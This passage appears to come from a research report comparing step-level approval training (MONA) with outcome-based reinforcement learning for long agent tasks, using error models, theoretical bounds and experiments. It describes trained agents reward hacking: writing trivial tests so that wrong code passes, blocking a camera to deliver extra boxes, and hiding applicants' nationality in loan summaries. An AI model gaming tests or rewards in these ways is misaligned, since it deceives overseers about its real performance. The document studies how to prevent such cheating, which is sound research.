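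Khanal and colleagues argue that such correlation makes long tasks fail more often than the formula predicts. For a fixed error rate per step, this is the wrong way round. Consider two steps, each with error rate $\varepsilon$. The probability that both succeed is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2+\text{Cov},$$

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if errors tend to occur together. With $\varepsilon=10\%$, independent errors leave 81% of attempts clean. If the two steps always fail together, 90% are clean, because the same number of errors falls on fewer attempts. Confusion after an error can still hurt the agent by making repair harder or by raising the average error rate.

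*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors accumulate over long tasks. In its simulated business systems, an agent calls software interfaces to complete a chain of up to 20 dependent subtasks. The benchmark also tests each subtask separately. Across 19 models, average success was 92.9% on single subtasks. Based on each model's rates on the separate subtasks, independent errors would give 41.4% success on chains of 20, but the models achieved 74.4%. That is about the success rate expected for four independent subtasks at the average single-subtask rate, since $0.929^4$ is 74.5%.

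Some of the gap arises because the chains were graded more leniently. The grader checked only the last subtask and any earlier ones it depended on, so an agent could skip some of the work. The 74.4% also comes from only nine simulated systems, after Wan and colleagues excluded two whose chains no model could complete at many lengths. With those included, success was 60.9%. All five researchers work at Postman, which sells tools for this kind of software. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but failures did cluster. On the nine systems, agents did the work correctly but gave a faulty final answer 169 times, and 167 of those failures came from two systems.

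### Forecasting the cost of approval from short tests

Suppose an agent trained on outcomes succeeds on 95% of 50-step tasks and one trained on approval succeeds on 90%. If errors are independent, the table above applies, and the agents will succeed on 61% and 37% of 500-step tasks. If each agent instead fails on a fixed set of tasks that it can't do at any length, the gap stays at five points. If ten 50-step stretches lower success only as much as two independent ones would, the ratio that Wan and colleagues found, the agents reach about 90% and 82%. The 50-step results are therefore compatible with a loss of 5, 9 or 24 points at 500 steps.

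Repeated attempts at the same tasks help show whether an agent's failures are random. If an agent succeeds 88% of the time and its failures are random, it should succeed five times out of five on about 53% of tasks. The strongest models in the APIFlow-Bench study lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points when Wan and colleagues required five successes out of five, so most of their failures fell on the same tasks each time. For agents like these, the formula would probably exaggerate the effect of a small loss spread over all steps. It would be of little use for estimating the effect of approval training that left agents unable to do additional kinds of task.

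A short test can favour the agent that does worse on long tasks. Suppose the outcome-trained agent errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors, while the approval-trained agent errs on only 0.5% but repairs 60%. On a 20-step task with no time for repairs, the outcome-trained agent succeeds 82% of the time and the approval-trained agent 90%. Over 500 steps with time for repairs, their effective error rates are 0.1% and 0.2% per step, so the outcome-trained agent succeeds 61% of the time and the approval-trained agent 37%. This is a realistic possibility, since Zhu and colleagues found that their outcome-trained models did better than the starting model with plenty of turns and sometimes worse with few.

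Researchers could guard against both mistakes by testing at several lengths and calculating, at each one,

$$R(T)=\frac{\ln S_{\text{approval}}(T)}{\ln S_{\text{outcome}}(T)}.$$

For success rates of 90% and 95%, $R$ is about 2, so the approval-trained agent has about twice the risk. If $R$ stays near 2 as tasks get longer, the approval-trained agent's success rate on a long task should be about the square of the outcome-trained agent's, however success declines with length. If the outcome-trained agent completes 75% of 500-step tasks, for example, the approval-trained agent should complete about 56%. If $R$ rises with length, approval has probably weakened something that matters more on long tasks, such as recovery. If $R$ falls, failures are probably concentrated in particular tasks, and the forecast from short tests is too pessimistic.

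The tests still have to include some long tasks. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict long-task reliability, and Mittal's results illustrate the difficulty. On a task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every attempt at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% at sixteen. These rates are rough, since they are consistent with about 15 attempts at each length, but no calculation based on the two shortest lengths could have predicted the drop.

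## How much can step-level approval lose in theory?

When a developer trains an agent on approval, much of any loss per step will come from errors in the overseer's scores. Reinforcement learning theory limits how many additional tasks the agent can fail because of those errors. At 500 steps the limit is too loose to be reassuring, although the same mathematics suggests that actual losses will often be much smaller. The theory also shows that an approval-trained agent should do at least as well as its overseer would, and that outcome training has its own weakness on very long tasks.

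### Scores that already count the future

Suppose the billing agent at step 40 can either search the code for the function that charges customers or open a configuration file. With the best possible continuation, it repairs the bug in 70% of attempts if it searches first and 69% if it opens the file first. These percentages are the values of the two actions. The value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected final result if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as well as possible, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best action in that state. The final result is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, so the values are probabilities of success.

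An overseer who scored these actions 0.70 and 0.69 would teach the agent to search. The one-step horizon would not hurt performance, because the score for step 40 already includes everything that steps 41 to 500 could achieve. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that MONA finds an optimal policy for the whole task if the immediate reward and the approval for each action add up to $Q^*$. They call this an "existence proof" because it shows that suitable scores exist, but not that any overseer could supply them.

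The overseer's scores can differ from the values without misleading the agent, as long as they are off by the same amount for every action in a given state. If the overseer is too pessimistic about step 40 and scores both actions 0.3 too low, the agent still searches.

### From scoring errors to failed tasks

Let $A(s,a)$ be the overseer's score, and suppose that every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. (In the formulas for long tasks, $\varepsilon$ was an error rate. Here it is the largest scoring error.) Training makes the agent choose the action $\hat a$ with the highest score, while the best action is $a^*$. Then

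$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\ \ge\ A(s,\hat a)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ A(s,a^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

The outer inequalities use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest score. The agent therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ at each step. The loss can reach $2\varepsilon$ when the overseer overrates the chosen action by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the best one by $\varepsilon$.

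The performance difference lemma turns losses at single steps into a loss on the whole task. Sham Kakade and John Langford published one of the first statements of it in 2002, according to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023). For a task of $H$ steps and an approval-trained policy $\hat\pi$, it gives

$$V^*(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(V^*(s_h)-Q^*(s_h,a_h)\big)\Big].$$

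The left side is the gap between the best possible success rate and the agent's own. Each term on the right is how much one action lowered the best achievable chance of success. This chance starts at $V^*(s_1)$ and ends at 1 or 0. Luck moves it up and down, but those movements average out, so only the agent's choices lower it on average. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that one can read the lemma as a form of credit assignment.

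No term exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon H$. With $\varepsilon=0.0002$ and $H=500$, the bound is 20 percentage points. An agent that could have completed 61% of repairs might complete only 41%.

An error of 0.0002 is a fiftieth of a percentage point. No one can judge a step that finely, and an overseer who gives whole marks out of ten cannot record a difference smaller than 0.1. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.001, the bound for 500 steps is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Doubling the length of the task halves the error allowed for the same guarantee. The theory therefore cannot guarantee that approval training will preserve reliability on long tasks, whatever the overseer's measured accuracy.

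### Why real losses should be smaller

The agent would lose the full 20 points only if every one of the 500 steps had an alternative exactly 0.04 points worse than the best action. The overseer would also have to make the largest possible error in favour of the worse action each time.

The loss is smaller at many steps. If the best action beats every alternative by more than $2\varepsilon$, the overseer still ranks it first and the agent loses nothing. An overseer whose scores are off by as much as 0.1 won't prefer deleting the billing code, worth 0.05, to searching it, worth 0.70. It may well prefer the configuration file, but then the agent loses only one point. A large scoring error does little damage when the alternatives are nearly as good as the best action, and undoing an action often takes only a few extra steps. The serious losses come from steps where the agent does something it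 can't undo and the overseer doesn't see the danger.

The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose the overseer compares two actions and its errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the true gap between the actions is $g$, the average loss is

$$g\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is never more than about $0.24\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.0002$, the loss over 500 steps would be at most 2.4 points, not 20. If the overseer judges similar steps afresh each time, much of the random error also averages out during training. The errors to worry about are consistent ones, such as always marking down agents that stop to reproduce the bug.

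However, the more thoroughly training searches the possible actions, the closer the agent gets to the worst case. An agent can write almost anything at a given step, so it chooses from far more than two actions, and reinforcement learning favours the ones the overseer overrates. The largest of 100 independent, normally distributed errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

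The bound also compares the approval-trained agent with the best possible success rate, which an outcome-trained agent doesn't reach either. If the outcome-trained agent falls 15 points short of that rate and the approval-trained agent falls 20 points short, switching to approval lowers the success rate by five points. How far outcome training falls short depends mainly on how much the agent can learn from the final result, and learning from it gets harder as tasks get longer.

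### What the scores have to get right

Since only the ranking of actions matters, there is an exact condition for approval to be harmless. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) states it for any reward on steps. Every policy that is best under the step rewards is also best for the outcome if and only if, at every history, all the actions that the step rewards rank highest are also best for the outcome. Ties can be harmful because the agent may choose either action when an overseer gives a good one and a slightly worse one the same score. An overseer can also break the condition by looking only at the latest message. If the same error message calls for undoing an edit in one attempt and continuing in another, a score based on the message alone can't be right in both.

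Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a small artificial task whose best policy can be calculated exactly. A model has to identify a hidden answer, and it can first use tools that give imperfect clues but carry a penalty. Models trained on the final result behaved much like the best policy. Models trained on a one-step score, the immediate gain in certainty minus the tool's penalty, behaved more like a rule that looks only one step ahead. The researchers then increased the share of later scores that counted towards the current action. Once the share reached a point between 0.90 and 0.95, the step rewards stopped misranking actions on the test histories, and further increases hardly changed the models' behaviour.

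The overseer in this experiment was deliberately short-sighted, whereas MONA requires far-sighted scores, so the experiment shows what happens if an overseer gives the wrong kind of score. Wu and colleagues caution that their results do not show how models respond to arbitrary errors in step rewards.

There is one way to add step rewards that cannot change which policy is best, even if the overseer is badly wrong. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published it in 1999 as potential-based shaping. The overseer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, for instance an estimate of how close the repair is to completion. The trainer adds the change in this number to the ordinary reward:

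$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma=1$, the added terms over a whole task sum to $\Phi(s_{H+1})-\Phi(s_1)$ because the intermediate values cancel. If the trainer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The agent's actions can't change this term, so the best policy stays the same, though a good estimate speeds up learning and a bad one may slow it down.

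This guarantee does not apply to MONA, because the potentials cancel only if training adds up the rewards of all the steps. With a one-step horizon, $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action, so the agent picks the action with the highest $r+\Phi(s')$. This is step-level approval, and none of the overseer's errors cancel. Shaping also does not prevent multi-step reward hacking. If overwriting the list of correct totals is the best way to pass the tests, it is still the best way after shaping.

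### The overseer's own level as a floor

So far the comparison has been with the best possible agent, which demands a lot from the overseer. An overseer can more easily judge how likely it would be to finish the task itself. Suppose the overseer scores each action by its own chance of completing the repair from the resulting state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on these scores does at least as well as the overseer from every state.

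Their proof uses a standard result, the policy improvement theorem. Suppose the overseer carries out all 500 steps, and then the agent takes over step 1 while the overseer does the rest. This can't lower the chance of success, because the agent picks the action from which the overseer is most likely to succeed, and the overseer's own choice was among the options. The same is true when the agent also takes over step 2, and so on through step 500. The agent doing all the steps is therefore at least as likely to succeed as the overseer doing them all.

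This is why MONA can do better than imitation, which at best reproduces the overseer's performance. The difference can be very large if the overseer makes careless mistakes but recognises the right action when it sees one. An overseer who makes a fatal slip on 1% of steps finishes a 500-step task about 0.7% of the time ($0.99^{500}$). But if it always scores the right action highest, the agent it trains will never slip. If it scores a fatal action highest on 0.1% of steps, the agent will succeed about 61% of the time.

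The floor has the same weakness as the bound. If the overseer misjudges its own chances by up to $\varepsilon$, the derivation above gives a floor $2\varepsilon H$ below the overseer's level. The floor also applies only to the reward measured in training, so it doesn't cover faults that the tests miss. It may be low as well. If the overseer could finish 40% of repairs and an outcome-trained agent finishes 61%, the theorem allows a loss of 21 percentage points.

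Farquhar and colleagues consider it very safe to score each step by how well the overseer could continue from it, but probably too restrictive, since people can often evaluate a plan they could not carry out. They usually prefer scores that forecast how well the agent itself would continue. If those forecasts were exact, each round of training would improve on the previous agent, not just on the overseer, and repeated rounds would approach the best possible policy. But the overseer would have to know what an increasingly capable agent could do from each position.

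Step-level approval can fail when experts misjudge a good action. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Suppose the move gave a 60% chance of winning and a conventional move 55%, but an expert would have scored them 0.3 and 0.5. Training on the expert's scores would have taught AlphaGo to avoid the better move. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. AlphaGo could learn it because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward has flaws, a move that baffles every expert might be brilliant or a way of cheating, and the overseer can't tell which.

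In this invented example, the expert underrated the move by 0.3, but the agent would lose only five points, because that is the true difference between the moves. Reliability on long tasks may depend more on avoiding blunders than on making brilliant moves. The Terminal-Bench results described earlier fit this view, since the trained model mostly combined familiar actions, which an overseer could approve without being surprised.

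A developer could try to raise the limit by using a stronger judge, such as a research team or a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such a judge may predict the reward without considering how the agent gets it. In the loan experiment, traders might notice that the agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in its summary, expect this to improve the decision score, and bid up the approval. The overseer would then reward a hack without understanding it.

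### States the overseer has not seen

The sum in the performance difference lemma covers the states that the approval-trained agent reaches, so the overseer has to be accurate in those states, not just in the ones other agents reach. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for imitation, where a learner copies an expert from examples of the expert's work. The learner may copy well in familiar states, but one mistake puts it in a state that no example covers, where it is more likely to make another.

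Suppose a learner makes a mistake in 0.1% of the states the expert visits but, after its first mistake, gets every later step wrong. Over 500 steps it makes about 107 mistakes on average. A learner with an error rate of 0.1% in all the states it reaches averages half a mistake over the same 500 steps. In general, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length when the training states come from the expert, but only in proportion to the length when they come from the learner. In DAgger, a method Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner acts, the expert labels what it should have done in the states it reached, and the learner trains on those labels.

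Approval training already resembles DAgger if the overseer scores the agent's own attempts as it learns. After the wrong edit at step 212, the overseer scores actions in a half-broken project, a state that a skilled engineer's examples would never contain. If the overseer scored a fixed set of expert attempts instead, the agent would get no practice recovering from such states.

The agent's own states can still be harder to judge. Suppose the overseer's largest error is 0.0002 in ordinary states but 0.01 when the project contains an unrepaired mistake, and the agent spends 25 of its 500 steps in such states. The 475 ordinary steps then contribute 19 points to the bound, and the other 25 contribute 50. A model that scores steps needs fresh examples for the same reason. If its training data came from an early version of the agent, a later version will reach states missing from that data.

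### Outcome signals fade on long tasks

Outcome training doesn't depend on an overseer's judgement of each step, but it has to learn the value of a step from results that arrive much later. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses how quickly this evidence fades. Consider two cases that differ only in whether step $t$ was good or bad. The number $\Delta^2$ measures how different the positions after step $t$ are, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. To tell the cases apart from final results, with a combined error probability of $\delta$, a learner needs at least

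$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\delta)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

attempts when the surviving difference is small. The number grows exponentially with the steps remaining. Emadi calculates that with $\eta=0.9$ and $\Delta^2=0.1$, a million attempts are enough to evaluate steps up to about 110 steps from the end. With $\eta=0.7$, they reach back only 32 steps.

In the billing repair, step 40 is 460 steps from the end. With $\eta=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, evaluating it from results alone would take at least about $10^{22}$ attempts, but this estimate is very sensitive to $\eta$. In the simplest case, a project is either sound or broken, and each step has the same small chance $p$ of switching it from one to the other, which gives $\eta=(1-2p)^2$. If $p$ is 2.5%, $\eta$ is about 0.9. If $p$ is 0.1%, $\eta$ is 0.996, and evaluating step 40 would take at least about 50 attempts. Emadi confirmed the predicted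 decay on artificial chains of states, not on long agent tasks, and lists estimating $\eta$ from data as future work. Mehta and colleagues' model improved through outcome training on attempts that often ran past 100 steps, so the lowest values of $\eta$ probably don't describe such agents.

Fading evidence is also less of a problem than it seems. An early mistake may not affect the result because the agent repaired it, in which case it did little harm. Or the agent may usually fail later anyway, so a good early step makes no difference yet. As the agent gets better at the later steps, the early ones will affect the result more, and outcome training can begin to improve them.

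Emadi shows that running many attempts from the same point, as GRPO does with its groups, does little to reveal the signal if the results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, even 500 attempts give no more information than five independent ones. This limit applies when the attempts share something the trainer hopes to learn about, such as an unnoticed early error. It does not apply to attempts sampled independently from one fixed state.

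Outcome feedback can do well under some conditions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose data requirement grows only with the cube of the number of steps, provided that the task has limited "coverability", a measure of how widely the situations that different policies reach can vary. Going from 50 to 500 steps would raise the guaranteed requirement a thousandfold, which is far from exponential growth. The paper also constructs a two-step task in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from a true reward at each step, so length is not the only thing that makes outcomes hard to learn from. Emadi argues that long chains in which any step may fail do not have limited coverability, because the variety of situations grows exponentially with length. Language models may have less difficulty, since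 they start with useful knowledge and can apply a habit learned on one task to thousands of others.

Step scores can be less noisy than outcomes because they don't depend on how the rest of the task turns out. Suppose that searching the code at step 40 raises the success rate from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this from outcomes at a 5% significance level, a trainer needs about 9,800 attempts with the search and as many without it. If an overseer scores the search 0.7 and the alternative 0.5 on average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16 scores of each are enough. But if the overseer preferred the wrong action, the agent would learn it just as quickly.

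The 20-point worst case consists of 500 losses of 0.04 points each, and an outcome-based trainer would need about 25 million attempts of each kind to detect any one of them in isolation. Outcome training would therefore probably miss many of these losses too, unless the same choice recurred across enough tasks. More data can reduce its errors but can't correct an overseer who consistently prefers the wrong action. Approval should therefore compare best when attempts are few or expensive, and outcome training should catch up as they accumulate. Researchers would need to compare the two methods at several amounts of training, because an experiment that trains both agents on the same small number of attempts could miss this change.

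## What happened when approval replaced outcome reward in experiments?

The most direct comparison so far favoured approval. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards, and the MONA agents behaved more as the researchers intended in all three environments. But the researchers had designed the environments so that an agent could earn more by cheating, and their language-model tasks had only two steps. Other researchers have done little to extend the comparison to tasks as long as a 500-step bug repair, and nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on a real coding agent.

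### Writing tests and then code

In the coding experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received short Python problems, such as working out whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. For each problem, it wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the same model, the overseer, gave each test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The researchers did not ask the overseer to judge whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

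An agent can cheat here using tests that are each correct. If all ten use triangles with two equal sides, a program that always answers "True" will pass them, even though it is wrong about every triangle with three different sides. To catch this, Farquhar and colleagues had ten to twenty better tests for each problem, which they kept out of training.

Suppose thorough tests lead to a 300-character program that passes eight tests out of ten, and trivial tests lead to a 100-character program that passes all ten. After length penalties, the programs earn 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The trainer multiplies the overseer's score for the tests by a tenth, so either set earns 0.1 if the overseer finds no fault with it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with both rewards, for a total of 0.3 with thorough tests and 0.9 with trivial ones. MONA credits that step with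 0.1 in both cases, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer trivial tests.

In this example, the penalty for long code accounts for two thirds of the difference. The researchers added the penalty to discourage a one-step trick, but it probably made this two-step trick more attractive.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten ordinary agents and ten MONA agents. The ordinary agents earned more of the reward they were trained on, but their programs did worse on the held-out tests. Agents in both groups tried trivial tests during training, so the MONA agents could have picked up the habit but didn't. The paper shows these results only as training curves, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state. In the loan study, the ordinary agents similarly earned extra reward from information they were meant to ignore, while the MONA agents did roughly as well as was possible without it.

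### What the coding result leaves out

Neither group trained on the held-out tests. An agent rewarded for passing good tests might have beaten both groups, and its lead over the MONA agents would have directly shown how much performance is lost by using approval. The published comparison instead measures how much damage a weak test suite does when the agent that writes it is also rewarded for passing it. Even the MONA agents still learned to write programs from test results.

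The agents also started from an artificially low level. Gemini's earlier training had already made it good at problems like these, so the researchers gave it room to improve by telling it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" whose task was to write an incorrect solution. They report that without this prompt, ordinary training still taught the agent to cheat, while MONA taught it nothing new. They also think the prompt affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

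MONA's agent therefore probably improved on the held-out tests by recovering a skill it already had. That is much easier than what outcome reward did for the open coding agents described earlier, which rose well above the level they had reached through supervised training. The overseer was the same model without the bad-programmer prompt. In theory, an agent trained on good approval should at least match its overseer, and here that might require only undoing the effect of the prompt. Testing the model without the prompt on the same problems would show whether approval training had added anything. In the discussion that followed the paper, one of the MONA researchers conceded that the overseer was stronger than the agent in this experiment because only the agent had been given the prompt.

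Two steps are also too few to reveal the losses that matter on long tasks. Doubling the error rate per step lowers success on the 500-step repair from 61% to 37%, but the same doubling would lower success on a two-step task only from 99.8% to 99.6%, a difference of one problem among the 500 held out for evaluation. The experiment also could not measure error recovery, because an agent that writes a bad program at the second step has no third step in which to fix it.

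The choice of environments matters as well. Suppose that approval gains $a$ percentage points of honest success on tasks where cheating pays and loses $b$ points on tasks where it doesn't. If cheating pays in a share $q$ of tasks, approval comes out ahead overall when

$$q>\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If approval gains 30 points on tasks where cheating is rewarded and loses 5 on the rest, it does better overall when cheating is rewarded in more than about 14% of tasks. In the MONA environments cheating was always rewarded, so $q$ was 1 and any gain was enough. The experiments give some idea of the gain $a$ but none of the loss $b$, which a developer with good tests would want to know.

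### A 50-move game with a perfect overseer

Farquhar and colleagues could not run longer tasks with language models, so they studied longer sequences in a simple game called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes two boxes towards a hole in one corner while a camera watches the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it delivers and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when the camera sees a box go in, or after 50 moves. An honest delivery of one box in 10 moves earns 0.90. But the agent can also use one box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes into the hole, which earns 1.75 if it takes 25 moves.

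The researchers built the approval from a second reward, hidden from the agent, that gave 1 for the first box and subtracted 1 for each further box. They computed the best possible policy for this reward and scored each move by how well that policy would do from the resulting position, which made the overseer perfect by construction. When they removed the approval and kept the one-step horizon, the agent did not learn the task, so its ability to plan a delivery came entirely from the overseer.

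*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes final rates for the neural-network version of this experiment from data files that the MONA team released. The table also includes the best result from Heath's own runs, in which the overseer had to learn how to score moves.

| Training | Cheated | Delivered one box as intended | Training moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
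| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, best learned approval (Heath) | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The contrast between the top two rows is real, but the 91.5% figure may be inflated by how the trials were selected. Farquhar and colleagues say that their plot of these runs shows the best of three trials, ranked by the reward the agent earned, and that one of the three ordinary agents never learned to cheat. Cheating earns more reward, so this ranking favors agents that cheat. If so, 91.5% describes how often a cheating agent cheats, and the chance that ordinary training produces a cheating agent was closer to two in three, based on only three trials. Heath instead describes the original runs as averages of ten trials, and the released rates don't settle which description is right.

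The 99.9% figure is more relevant to reliability, and it is encouraging, though limited. In theory, a one-step horizon doesn't reduce performance when the overseer's scores are perfect. The experiment shows that PPO can achieve this in practice with a neural network, without computing the answer exactly.

However, the task requires far fewer moves than its 50-move limit. Neither box starts on the edge of the grid, so both start in the four central squares, and a box needs at most four pushes to reach the hole. The agent uses its other moves to get to the correct side of the box.

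### When the overseer has to learn

Heath, an independent researcher, wanted to know what happens without a perfect overseer. Heath chose the Camera Dropbox game because its code is public, while the reinforcement learning procedure for the Gemini experiments includes proprietary details. Heath reran the version of the game that computes policies exactly, then built a new training setup with several kinds of approval for the neural-network version.

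For learned approval, Heath sampled moves from recorded games and trained two simple classifiers on them. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating. Approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with a 60% chance of leading to an honest delivery and a 10% chance of leading to cheating would score 0.5.

The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it delivered a single box as intended in only 11.9% of games, 88 points below the result with a perfect overseer. Heath thinks the agent was undertrained, so the imperfect overseer may not explain the gap. The amount of training supports this view. The agent trained for 1,536 moves, or about 31 games if each runs to the limit, whereas a million moves would be at least 20,000 games.

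The agent's average score supports the same conclusion. Heath reports a true return of −0.363. Under the original game's scoring, running out of time without a delivery scores −0.5. If every unsuccessful game ended that way, those games would contribute −0.44 to the average, and the successful ones must have taken about 35 moves each, which is very slow for a task that needs at most four pushes. An agent that wandered around the board and occasionally bumped a box into the hole would produce similar figures.

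So the experiment can't separate the effect of a weak overseer from that of a short training run. The other settings don't help much, because Heath tried budgets of only 768 to 3,072 moves, all far below a million, and ran most settings only once. The best run used classifiers trained on 512 examples, although Heath also tried 2,048. With single runs, this may well be chance. The new setup also used a different neural network and rescaled the rewards, and either change could have affected learning.

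The absence of cheating is no more informative. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, and cheating in this game takes more skill than solving it honestly. With longer training, the same approval might have produced a competent agent that was honest or one that cheated.

Heath's overseer also had help that a real one might not get. Training a classifier to recognise cheating requires someone to supply labelled examples of it, but the main attraction of MONA is that it should work even when the overseer can't recognise the cheat. The classifiers also predicted how games turned out, so their scores depended on outcomes more than approval in the strict MONA sense does.

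### Rewarding resemblance to an expert

Language models have also learned from step scores alone in work unrelated to scheming. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train small models on problems so hard that every attempt fails, so outcome reward has nothing to reinforce.

Their method starts with an expert's solution and cuts it into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's first few steps, reasons privately, and proposes the next one. A program then compares the proposal with what the expert actually did and gives a reward of

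$$R=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching elements in the two texts and $T$ is their combined length. Identical steps score 1 and steps with nothing in common score 0. A badly formatted answer scores −1. The reward does not cover the private reasoning, so the model is free to reach the expert's step in its own way.

Each step is a separate training example with its own reward, so no credit passes between steps and the final answer doesn't affect the score. In both respects the method resembles MONA, but it scores a step by its similarity to a known good step, whereas an overseer would estimate how useful the step is. Suppose the expert in the billing repair typed "open billing.py". A character comparison gives 0.76 to "cat billing.py", which would also display the file, and 0.87 to "open mailing.py", which opens the wrong file. An overseer who understood the task would rank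 "cat billing.py" higher.

Outcomes still help to choose the examples, as they did in Golubev and colleagues' supervised training. The method assumes expert solutions that reach the correct answer. For the coding version, Deng and colleagues used attempts whose repairs had been verified as correct.

### Mathematics with and without the final answer

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, measured three of the sets in two ways, and averaged the seven scores.

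| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% |
| Imitating full expert reasoning | 16.6% |
| Outcome reward | 24.5% |
| Outcome reward, starting part-way through expert solutions | 26.6% |
| Similarity to the expert's whole solution | 25.9% |
| Similarity to the expert's steps | 27.6% |
| Similarity to the expert's steps, then outcome reward | 28.3% |

A language model trained only on step scores beat one trained only on outcome reward by about three points, with the same starting point and the same problems. This is one of the few cases in which a language model did better without any outcome reward. Adding outcome reward afterwards improved the result by another 0.7 points.

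Those margins are uncertain because the seven scores that Deng and colleagues list for the step-trained model average 26.9%, not the reported 27.6%. The averages in the other rows match their scores. Either one of the step-trained model's listed scores is wrong or its average is. If the average is wrong, the lead over outcome reward shrinks to 2.4 points and the gain from adding outcome reward afterwards doubles to 1.4 points.

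Some of the scores are also noisy. Three of the seven come from a single attempt at each problem on small tests. One of these tests has 30 problems, so solving one more raises the score by 3.3 points. Deng and colleagues also report steadier scores for these three tests, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The step-trained model averaged 13.2% against the outcome-trained model's 11.1% on the 2024 AIME, but trailed it by 0.5 and 0.3 points on the other two tests. Adding outcome reward to the step-trained model raised the three averages by 0.6, 0.1 and 1.5 points.

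The step scores don't explain all of the improvement either. The model in the fourth row of the table also learned from outcome reward, but it began its attempts near the end of an expert's solution and then worked backwards to earlier starting points, which made success common enough to learn from. It came within a point of the step-trained model, or within 0.3 points if the recalculated average is right. Much of the advantage over plain outcome training therefore probably came from having expert solutions to learn from, whichever reward was used.

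The step-trained result also depended on a filter that dropped training examples on which the model's attempts all earned nearly the same reward. Without the filter, the step-trained model averaged 24.7%, about the same as the starting model. The outcome-trained model had an equivalent filter, so the comparison between them is fair.

The conditions were about as favourable to step scores as possible, because the model was small and had only 1,000 problems, which were hard for it. Outcome training did far more for the larger coding agents described earlier. A three-point lead on these problems doesn't predict what would happen with a stronger model and many more attempts.

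### Step scores on software repairs

Deng and colleagues then applied the method to software. They split 5,000 repairs made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into about 134,000 training steps, about 27 per repair. Each step was a command to the coding environment. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model already specialised in code, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

The trained model repaired 8.6% of the bugs, compared with 3.2% for the starting model and 4.2% for SWE-Gym-7B, which another team had trained from the same starting model by imitation. That is about double SWE-Gym-7B's score, but on 500 tasks it amounts to only about 43 repairs instead of 21. When the models were told which files to change, the figures were 14.8%, 5.8% and 8.4%.

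Some of the gain over SWE-Gym-7B could come from a better teacher. Deng and colleagues call the comparison direct and fair, but SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so it must have learned from different examples. They also report no outcome-trained model for software and no outcome stage after the step scores, because they regarded online reinforcement learning on such tasks as impractical. It is therefore unknown whether outcome reward would have added anything in software, the domain that matters most here.

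The evaluation also required less persistence than the training examples contained. The software around the model had it find the files to change and then write the repair, so the model did not have to choose 27 commands in a row and deal with the consequences of each one.

On long tasks the method would also share the main weakness of imitation. During training the model always continues from an expert's history, so it practices recovering only from mistakes the expert made and corrected. An overseer who scored the model's own attempts would avoid this problem, but would have no expert answer to compare with each step.

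Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on high-quality expert work that divides cleanly into steps. That restricts it to tasks that some other agent can already do. A developer trying to train the most capable agent yet may have no such expert, and would then have to rely on an overseer's judgement.

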